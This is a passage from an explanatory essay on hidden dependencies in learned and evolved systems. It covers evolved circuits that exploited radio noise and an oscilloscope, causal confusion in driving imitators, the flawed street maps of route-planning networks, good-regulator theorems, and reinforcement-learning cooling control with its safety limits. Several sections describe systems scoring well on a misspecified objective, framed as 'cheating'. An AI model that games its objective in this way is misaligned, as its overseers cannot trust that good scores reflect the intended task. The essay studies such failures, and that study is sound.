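The evidence for the radio explanation is good but indirect. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close to the board, stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was in contact with earth. This confirmed the high impedance but did not identify the source of the signals. Bird and Layzell introduce their explanation with "it seems" and describe no test in which they switched off the nearby computers.

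Popular accounts are less careful. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated" by becoming a radio. No rule required a circuit to generate its own oscillation. The designers wanted this but didn't include it in the score. In the terms used for the CoinRun agent, the fault was in the objective, because the circuits scored well on it.

### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the switches

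In an earlier experiment, Layzell tried to evolve a NOT gate, which outputs high when its input is low and low when its input is high. After about 2,000 generations without success, the search found a circuit that worked slightly, and 50 generations later one that worked almost perfectly. This circuit did not use the board's connection to zero volts, so in theory it should not have worked at all.

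The current was flowing to zero volts through the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working. Anyone checking the output on its screen would therefore have seen a near-perfect NOT gate every time.

Layzell also replaced the transistors with others of the same kind, and the score barely changed. An engineer who ran only this test would have concluded that the gate was robust. The oscillators' frequency, by contrast, changed by as much as 30 per cent when the researchers swapped in nominally identical transistors.

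Some of the oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Tiny disturbances in the supply voltage were apparently the cause, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. If the computer set up the same circuit again, it ran whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, which only one order of switching produced. The finished wiring was the same in either order, so a complete circuit diagram would not have shown the difference.

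### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The Sussex researcher Adrian Thompson had found similar effects inside a single chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes his search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can reconnect.

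The task is easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought it could not be done under those limits. He used 100 cells, each of which passes on a signal in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long.

A string of 1,800 bits configured the cells. The computer played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, then scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson, too, had to close a loophole in the scoring. Under a simpler version of the score, circuits that just copied the input to the output scored slightly above zero because the measuring equipment responded slightly to frequency, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted the score until such circuits got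 zero.

Running 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took two to three weeks. By the end, the best circuit switched cleanly between 5 volts and 0 volts with no visible delay. Its predecessors had produced outputs that, Thompson writes, would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high amplification, which designers normally drive fully on or fully off. In the evolving circuits, the gates also took intermediate values.

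To find out which cells mattered, Thompson's program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept it fixed if performance did not suffer. In the end, 32 cells were left unfixed. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, but fixing them made the circuit worse. One such cell was essential even though no neighbour used its result. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. How the circuit measured time is still uncertain, although Bird and Layzell mention unintended capacitance in the chip as a possibility.

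Temperature was another unlisted influence, because the circuit's only measure of time was the physical behaviour of its parts. Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it was exposed to during the search. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

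### Two lists of sensors

According to Cariani (1998), a device's sensors determine which distinctions it can make. The designers intended the NOT gate and the tone circuit to have one input each, and the oscillator to have none. Between them, the circuits also responded to radio waves, disturbances in the mains supply, temperature and the order in which switches had closed. The designers could not have found these inputs on the circuit diagram, because they depended on properties of the materials and the room.

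The physical parts of these systems responded to many influences from the start, and the search tried configurations until some of those influences raised the score. Nobody added a new input, as the office manager did by connecting a clock.

Bird and colleagues use Cariani's classification to explain how this differs from ordinary learning. A learning robot changes how it responds to readings from sensors that its builders chose, which is like forming new words from a fixed alphabet, whereas constructing a new sensor is like adding a letter to the alphabet. Bird and colleagues identify three conditions for constructing a sensor: the device operates in the physical world, its basic parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to a wide range of influences.

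The circuits "made their own sensors" only in the sense that the search connected tracks, switches and transistors already on the board so that some of them worked as an aerial.

### Why a simulation would have missed the radio

Bird and Layzell argue that such a result is practically impossible to get in simulation. A programmer has to specify how each outside influence affects each simulated sensor, and keeps the calculation manageable by including only the parts of the environment that seem relevant. The simulated search can combine the listed influences in surprising ways, but it cannot use one that is missing. The radio noise of the laboratory's computers would have been missing, because no one would have thought to include it in a model of ten transistors.

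They consider the reply that a sensor could still be new to the simulated device. They answer that choosing from a finite list somebody wrote in advance is not the same as constructing a sensor.

They simulated an evolved oscillator with all the unintended capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated circuit did not oscillate. They also simulated a circuit that depended on the oscilloscope, representing the instrument as a resistance, and this simulation worked. Simulation could confirm the oscilloscope's effect once they knew about it, but they had to discover that effect in the physical circuit.

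The argument is strong as a practical point but weaker as a general one. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether a purely computational process can produce new basic elements. Simulation doesn't remove hidden dependence either. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor. Most simulations assume it has an amplification factor of 350, but real ones range from 200 to 800. A circuit evolved in simulation may rely on an unlisted condition, the software's exact value of 350, and then fail when somebody builds it.

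### Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensor in this way. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask described it in 1958. He put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest, and threads that carried no current dissolved. Because the threads conducted better than the solution, they changed where current flowed next.

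Pask rewarded the system by increasing its current, which let more threads grow. He did not specify their shape. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution all affected the growth, so any of them could become an input if it helped bring more current. He trained one dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew other systems that responded to magnetism or acidity.

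The evidence for Pask's device is much weaker than for the Sussex circuits. Bird and Di Paolo (2008), in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, rely partly on the recollections of Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer, who was there when they first tried sound in 1956 or 1957. Beer remembered hanging a microphone out of a window to catch the dawn traffic in Baker Street while Pask watched the dish and announced that it was growing an ear. He could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. It is also unclear from his account how the sound reached it. If it came through wires from the microphone, the two men had supplied part of the sensor themselves. Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication.

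### What the circuits lose elsewhere

A circuit that depends on its surroundings may fail when they change. When Thompson moved his final population of circuits to a different area of the same chip, the best one's score fell by about 7 per cent. Layzell later wrote that this circuit failed to work there, which is harsher than Thompson's figures suggest. Another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new area, and after 100 more generations the search had restored perfect performance. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolved hardware, told Salon that researchers had used a faulty wire by mistake in some experiments, and that many of the most promising circuits stopped working when they repaired it.

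In return, the search finds designs that engineers would not try, such as oscillators without capacitors and a tone detector with 32 cells. Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need much more silicon for the same task, though he concedes that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. Engineers could learn new techniques from such circuits, but only if they can work out how the circuits work. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain their oscillators, partly because they could not probe inside the switches.

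Conventional design deliberately gives up some of this efficiency. An engineer who knows the amplification factor of a particular BC109 transistor can build an amplifier with two external resistors, but a design that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components. Digital designers similarly restrict gates to two values and coordinate them with clocks so that they can understand each part separately. Bird and Layzell say that constraints like these would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but would sacrifice the possible advantages of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

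Restricting the search to reliable components does not guarantee a reliable circuit. The gates in Thompson's chip had a normal commercial temperature range, but the circuit made from them worked only over a 10°C range. Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward circuits that worked on all of them. Layzell thought this was the only practical way to get a wide temperature range without fixing design rules in advance, but he wondered whether it would be too limiting, since a circuit could no longer use any property that varied between the chips.

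Researchers have since returned to these questions with current chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested how well evolved circuits tolerate temperature changes and how well they transfer to other chips. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeats Thompson's experiment on a modern chip and reports a working tone detector.

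Testing on several chips protects against the differences researchers think to include. Thompson planned to vary the chip, temperature and supply voltage, and accepted that he could not test every combination. His plan might not have caught the radio circuits, because ten boards in one laboratory can all pick up signals from the same computers.

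## What good performance shows about a controller's knowledge

Layzell's NOT gate worked almost perfectly as long as his oscilloscope stayed connected. A learned controller can also do well because of something its designers never considered. People usually judge such a controller by its results and, if those are good, infer that it has learned what matters for the task. Experiments with driving programs and route planners show how this inference fails, and theorems dating back to 1970 give conditions under which it holds.

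### Braking when the brake light is on

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats each demonstration as a list of pairs (Xₜ, Aₜ), where Xₜ is what the expert could observe at time t and Aₜ is what the expert then did. A neural network learns to predict Aₜ from Xₜ, and in use it takes the action it predicts.

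de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, begin with an imagined example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road. The other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the recorded actions well, but on the road only the network without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the brake light is on, so it has more information and drives worse.

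The brake light is an effect of braking, yet it predicts braking well because drivers keep the brake down for a while. Suppose the light shows whether the brake was down one video frame earlier, and a recording of 10,000 frames contains 20 stops of 50 frames each. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on makes two mistakes per stop, because it starts braking one frame late and releases the brake one frame late. That is 40 mistakes in total, or 99.6 per cent accuracy. A policy that watches for pedestrians and misjudges one frame in a hundred is only 99 per cent accurate. But on the road, the policy that follows the light never brakes, because the light cannot come on until the car has braked.

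The causal structure explains the coincidence. The situation a moment earlier, including the driver's last action, influences everything in the current picture:

- earlier situation → pedestrian in view → driver brakes
- earlier situation → brake light on

The driver is braking now because of the pedestrian, not the light, but the pedestrian and the light tend to appear together because both depend on earlier events. De Haan and colleagues call the light a nuisance variable.

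Engineers normally test a learned policy on demonstrations they held back from training. That test cannot reveal this error, because the expert was also driving in those recordings and the light came on when the expert braked. Once the policy drives, its own actions determine when the light comes on, so the policy itself causes a distribution shift.

Someone could expose the error by switching the light on by hand and watching whether the expert brakes. The recordings give P(Aₜ | Xₜ), the probability of an action when an observation occurs. A policy that has to work under distribution shift needs P(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)), the probability of the action when someone intervenes to set the observation. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can get the second probability right only by learning which observations cause the expert's actions.

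Peter Watts's science-fiction novel *Starfish* (1999) has an example of the same error, in which a ventilation controller turns out to be following a clock in view of its camera. Anyone who judged the controller by air quality would find nothing wrong until the clock stopped. The office controller could also learn to follow a clock if meetings always started on the hour.

### Experiments with the previous action as an input

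De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the network also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit in the corner of the screen. In the other condition, random noise replaced the number, and the Atari screen was left unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations.

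The imitators' scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew when they lacked the extra input, but imitators that had it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same scores, or never reached them. In Pong, adding the previous action as an input reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in actual play, so choosing the policy with the lower held-out error would have selected the worse player.

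The researchers had planted these false cues, but they also reproduce results from a case in which nobody planted any. Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from an overhead view, and one network also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
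| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Past positions are useful to a driver, but they also show what the driver has just been doing, so a network can predict well by assuming the driver will keep doing the same thing. De Haan and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence that this problem is common in realistic settings, and they mention two other driving studies in which information about the past made an imitator worse. However, the ranges for collisions overlap widely, and Wang and colleagues did not set out to test for this cause. The table shows that the network that predicted better drove worse, and causal confusion is a likely explanation, but the table cannot confirm it.

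None of this contradicts Blackwell's theorem, because a network that receives the brake light as an input could still ignore it. But behavioural cloning selects the policy that best matches the recordings, rather than the one that drives best, and using the light improves that match.

### Finding the real causes by switching inputs off

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage trains one network to handle every possible set of causes, because training a separate network for each would take too long. Each of the n inputs either influences the expert or does not, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets, or 16,384 for Hopper, which has 14 inputs. For every training example, the researchers draw a random list G of n zeros and ones, hide the inputs marked with a zero, and give the network G and the remaining inputs. By the end of training, the network can imitate the expert from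 any selection of inputs.

The researchers cannot tell from the demonstrations which selection of inputs is right, so they next collect new evidence. In one version, the network performs the task for an episode with some of its inputs hidden, and the researchers record the total reward. They then use linear regression to give each input a weight, which is higher if episodes went better with that input available. They draw the next selection G from the distribution p(G) ∝ exp(w · G), where w is the list of weights, so helpful inputs appear more and more often. In the other version, the researchers find situations in which different selections would lead to different actions, and ask the expert what to do.

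On MountainCar and Hopper, the first version found the true causes within tens of episodes. A rival method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking the expert also worked on both tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the imitator gets into. For similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. In the Atari games, asking the expert did not help, but running the policies did. The researchers found that in Pong the network had learned to ignore the digit in the corner, but not the ball or the paddles.

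The method needs each input to represent one thing. No single pixel represents "the brake light", so for the games a separate network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. When the researchers deliberately mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward after expert questions fell from −140 to −165. They also tested the remedy only where they had planted the false cue themselves. Somebody also has to let a possibly bad policy act, which is harmless in Pong but could kill someone on a road. An office manager could take that risk by disconnecting the clock for a week and comparing the air quality.

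### A route planner with an impossible map

The policy that follows the brake light would fail on its first drive, but other programs do their real task well and have still learned something very different from what their designers imagine. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the kind used in language models to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. They trained the networks only to predict the next item in these lines, without giving them the map.

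One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. For starts and destinations that were not paired in the training data, all three produced a legal route 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

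The networks also passed the usual tests for a world model, a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, and a simple statistical readout of their internal activity identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues show why testing single moves proves little about what a program knows. They use a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Two players drop discs until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two boards may also differ in a way that matters only hundreds of moves later.

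The researchers therefore test whole series of moves. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two routes lead to different situations, the network should accept different continuations, which they call distinction. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

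They also added detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, then let it continue. A legal route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of steps | At 10% | At 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
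| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

A rough calculation suggests that one unexpected turn was enough to make the first network fail on most journeys. Its training routes average about 41 items, so with detours at 1 per cent of steps, about a third of the routes would contain at least one detour, which is about the share that failed.

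This is strange, because a driver who has taken a wrong turn can plan a new route from the new intersection. The network would probably have found the way if it had been given that intersection as a fresh starting point. With the earlier directions still in the text, it failed to treat the intersection as the same place, and the low compression scores measure this failure.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of a network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting map had streets running in physically impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

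But the incoherent map came from the network trained on random wandering, which handled detours at 10 per cent of steps with no measurable drop in performance, so an incoherent map doesn't necessarily lead to bad driving. The distinction scores match the detour results better than the map does, although three networks are too few to establish a rule.

The training data seem to matter most. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so a network trained on them never sees a recovery from one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly. They also gave seating puzzles to large language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. Much stronger models have since replaced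 GPT-4, so that score is not evidence about current systems.

### The good regulator theorem

Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, have argued since 1970 that a controller cannot perform well without a model of the system it controls. The best-known statement of this argument is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970).

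In their theorem, a system is in state s with probability p(s), the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). The regulator is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy follows a rule r = h(s), with exactly one response to each state.

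To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes responds with r₁ and sometimes with r₂. If these lead to different outcomes, moving a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, alternating between them is unnecessary, and a simpler regulator would always use the same one.

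Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They concede that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but consider those unnecessarily complex.

The good regulator theorem proves much less than the title of its paper claims. Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator would count as a model even if it just passed its input straight through. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that h, the rule that maps the system's state to the regulator's action, may even be constant. By that standard, a fan that always runs at medium speed would count as a model of the office. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, whereas a real controller has only its sensors. Finally, the theorem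 defines good regulation as low entropy in the outcome, which requires only that the outcome stays the same, so an office at a steady 3,000 ppm of CO2 would count as perfectly regulated.

Wentworth proposes conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator first receives information about the system and has to store a summary of it. Later information determines which of many tasks it has to do. The summary must be as small as possible but still allow the best decision in every task. If the tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different decisions in at least one of them, the summary has to contain exactly the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign to the system's states. A ventilation controller with one fixed task does not meet these conditions, so it could store only the fan speed it will need later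 and discard everything else.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the wide scope of the original claim but changes the meaning of "model". The paper considers the controller and its surroundings together and marks some of their joint states as good. The controller regulates if there is a set of good states that the pair never leaves after entering it. An observer can then always interpret the controller's internal states as beliefs about the surroundings, which the controller updates when its sensor readings change. The theorem covers even simple robots that seem to manage without any model. But the beliefs may be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer attributes them to the system. Because the theorem applies to every controller that regulates, even a thermostat, it can't be used to find out whether a particular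 controller follows the people or the clock.

### Coping with many changes

More recent theorems reach stronger conclusions because they assume much more of the controller. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must decide well after any of a large set of changes to its surroundings. A change may fix a variable at some value (emptying a room) or shift it (adding ten to the head count), and it may occur only with a certain probability. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible, must never exceed a small amount δ.

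For almost all decision problems of this kind, an outsider can work out from the agent's decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that influences the score, including ones the agent cannot observe. The reconstruction is exact when δ = 0. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing.

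A toy example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. A forecaster scores a point for correctly saying whether a meeting room is full or empty. The room is full with probability p, which an outside observer doesn't know. Somebody then fills the room with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so the chance that it is full becomes q + (1 − q)p. A perfect forecaster switches from "empty" to "full" when this chance passes one half. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt use switching points like this one, over many combinations of changes, to recover the whole causal diagram.

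The converse of their theorem also holds. Anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions after any such change, so the knowledge and the ability imply each other. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To judge risks well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

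The assumptions are demanding because the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision must not influence the part of the world that determines its score. A forecaster meets the second condition, but a driver or a ventilation controller does not. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this condition, because it mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Pursuing many goals

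Richens and colleagues cover agents that do act on their surroundings. The agent always sees the complete state s. Action a leads to the next state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the store room, then the workshop", or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, so δ is now a failure rate.

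From such an agent's choices alone, an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method relies on either-or goals. For example, a door might open with an unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. In a simplified version, the robot chooses between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. As k rises, the robot switches goals close to the expected number of openings, which reveals the probability.

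If an event has an even chance of happening (P = 0.5) and the agent performs optimally, the error in its estimate of P is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent that fails often must also have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be as large as about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore be excellent at fairly long tasks and badly wrong about accidents that happen one time in a hundred.

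At depth 1, where the agent must reach its goal with its next action, the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could derive one from the agent's choices. They construct an agent that is optimal for these goals and makes the same choices whatever the probability of a transition is, so nobody can learn that probability by observing them.

The researchers also ran a small experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

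Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses a model to plan. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, which few real controllers do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds when agents see only part of their environment.

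### Why the theorems and the experiments agree

The theorems do not rule out a planner with near-perfect routes and a wrong map, because they assume success over a wide range of changes or goals. None of the failing programs had succeeded over such a range.

The policy that follows the brake light learned from one task and one kind of driving, and it scored well on recordings in which the expert controlled the car. It fails badly if someone sets the light independently of the traffic, so it does not meet Richens and Everitt's condition. Their theorem is a reason to expect trouble, since an agent with a wrong causal diagram must do badly after some change. For an imitator, taking control of the car from the expert is enough of a change to cause this failure.

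The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, and the taxi networks had only such goals, although they look more general because they accepted thousands of destinations. "Reach this intersection" is a single step, however many streets lie on the way. At depth 2 the limit would be very strict. A move on a street map has a certain result, so P is 0 or 1 and the permitted error is zero. A planner that succeeded reasonably often at every goal of the form "go to A and then to B, or else to C" would therefore have to determine the streets exactly. Nobody trained the taxi networks on such goals, and their input had room for only one destination.

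A long record of good readings from the office controller is weak evidence of what it has learned, because the record covers only one objective, in a building where staff booked the rooms and the controller could adjust only the fan. The manager could learn more from a week of deliberate changes than from another year of similar readings. The manager could enter a false head count while the floor is empty and see whether the fan responds, or override the fan for an hour and watch how the controller recovers. Another test would be to fill the same room once with a booking and once without, and compare the air quality.

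Each of these tests covers only a cue that somebody thought of, but Richens and Everitt's theorem requires changes to every variable that influences the score. In this office, one such variable is the number of people who came in through the garage, which the badge feed does not record.

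## Cooling plants run by reinforcement learning

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have given a real cooling controller a larger role in steps similar to those of the imaginary office controller. The first version advised the operators of Google's data centres, the next ran the cooling equipment directly, and a successor ran the cooling plants at two sites outside Google. The engineers published much of what went wrong.

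### From advice to direct control

The computers in a data centre turn electricity into heat, and pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) remove it. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid settings that would push either past its operating limits.

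In a live test, the site used 40 per cent less energy for cooling. Evans and Gao's graph of a typical day shows that PUE fell sharply when the engineers turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Managers still decided at this stage whether to act on the advice, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) traces the move to direct control to the operators' experience with the earlier system. They had learned better practices from its recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new version therefore sent its chosen settings to the plant every five minutes. Its sensors and purpose were much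 the same as before, but it could now change the equipment itself instead of only giving advice.

Giving the system direct control also removed a check, because operators could previously reject a recommendation for reasons nobody had written down. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the new version. For example, the system discards actions it is not confident about, and the plant's own software checks the rest against a separate list of limits. If the system breaks a limit, the plant switches to a neutral state, and operators can take back control at any time. The engineers also restricted the system to a narrower range of operating conditions than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result.

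When the direct version started, each unit of cooling took 12 per cent less energy than in the past, and nine months later it took about 30 per cent less. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger saving to more data. However, they compared the system with past performance, not with the old rules running over the same period, so other changes may have contributed. The 30 per cent is also not directly comparable with the earlier 40 per cent, because the two figures use different measures.

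### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied the approach at two new sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers called their controller BCOOLER.

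A cooling plant sends cold water around buildings to cool the air, and the water returns warmer. Chillers move this heat into a second loop, the condenser water, and outdoor cooling towers release it by evaporation. Fixed rules normally determine which machines run and what their setpoints are. A setpoint is a target, such as a water temperature, that a machine's own controller is designed to maintain.

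BCOOLER had more to control than the data-centre system. It had several chillers to coordinate and extra decisions, such as how many pumps to run, and the demand for cooling changed as people came and went. Its objective was to use as little energy in the plant as possible. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on.
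2. It generates about 100,000 candidate actions. Each is a combination of 12 settings that obeys the managers' limits on settings.
3. For each candidate, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value that certain readings will reach, such as the temperature of the supply water.
4. It discards every candidate that would probably push one of those readings past a limit. To be cautious, it adds a margin equal to the spread of the ten predictions.
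5. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest μ + σ, where μ is the average of the ten power predictions and σ is their spread. In 5 per cent of decisions it explores, choosing at random but favouring candidates with a low μ − σ.
6. The building management system checks the chosen settings and may change them before passing them to the machines.

The limits in step 2 make the search manageable. Seven of the 12 settings are continuous and five are whole numbers, such as how many cooling towers to run. Even with four values for each continuous setting, there are 4⁷ × 432, or about 7 million, combinations, and BCOOLER has one minute to choose one.

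The ten networks have the same design but start from different random values, so they tend to disagree about actions that are rare in the data. Suppose they predict 500 kW for action A with a spread of 5, and 490 kW for action B with a spread of 20. BCOOLER normally adds the spread to the prediction and picks A, because 505 is lower than 510. When it explores, it subtracts the spread and is more likely to pick B, because 470 is lower than 495. The team retrained the networks every day, so the result of trying B could improve the next day's predictions.

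*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning, but not Google's data-centre system unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similar. The distinction is narrow here, since BCOOLER also predicts a short way ahead and searches for the best action. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning because it repeatedly acts, records the results and uses them to improve its choices.

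### A trial on alternating days

To compare BCOOLER with the fixed rules, the researchers let each control the plant on alternate days, for three months per site. They left out the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's score. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building. It kept readings within their limits about as often as the fixed rules did. Trane had tuned those rules before the trial, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant.

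The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were greatest in cooler weather and at low demand. A controller has few choices when machines run near full capacity, so savings could be smaller over a year with a long, hot summer. Savings also grew over time, but the researchers can't separate the effect of more data from that of software fixes and autumn weather. The researchers all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so the evaluation was not independent.

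### Networks that ignored their own actions

The team started with less than a year of records of cooling under the fixed rules. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well. But when the researchers changed the settings in a network's input, its prediction often stayed the same.

The fixed rules always gave the same response to the same situation, and many settings had never changed. If two pumps always run, the records don't show how the plant behaves with only one. A network trained on these records could therefore ignore the settings and predict energy use almost as accurately from the other measurements.

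Ignoring the settings would not matter if the network were used only to forecast energy use, but it makes the network useless to a controller that searches among possible settings. At any given moment, the candidates all come with the same 50 measurements and differ only in their settings, so the network predicts the same energy use for all of them. As with causal confusion in driving programs, accuracy on old records did not reveal the fault.

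The researchers found the fault with sensitivity tests. They first used expert knowledge and past data to work out how changing one setting should affect the plant. For example, in similar weather, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 700 kW, but less at 2,800 kW. The researchers then gave a network a real data point with two chillers, changed only the number of chillers to one, and compared the change in its prediction with the change they expected. In early versions of the network, the prediction did not change at all.

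They eventually had a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

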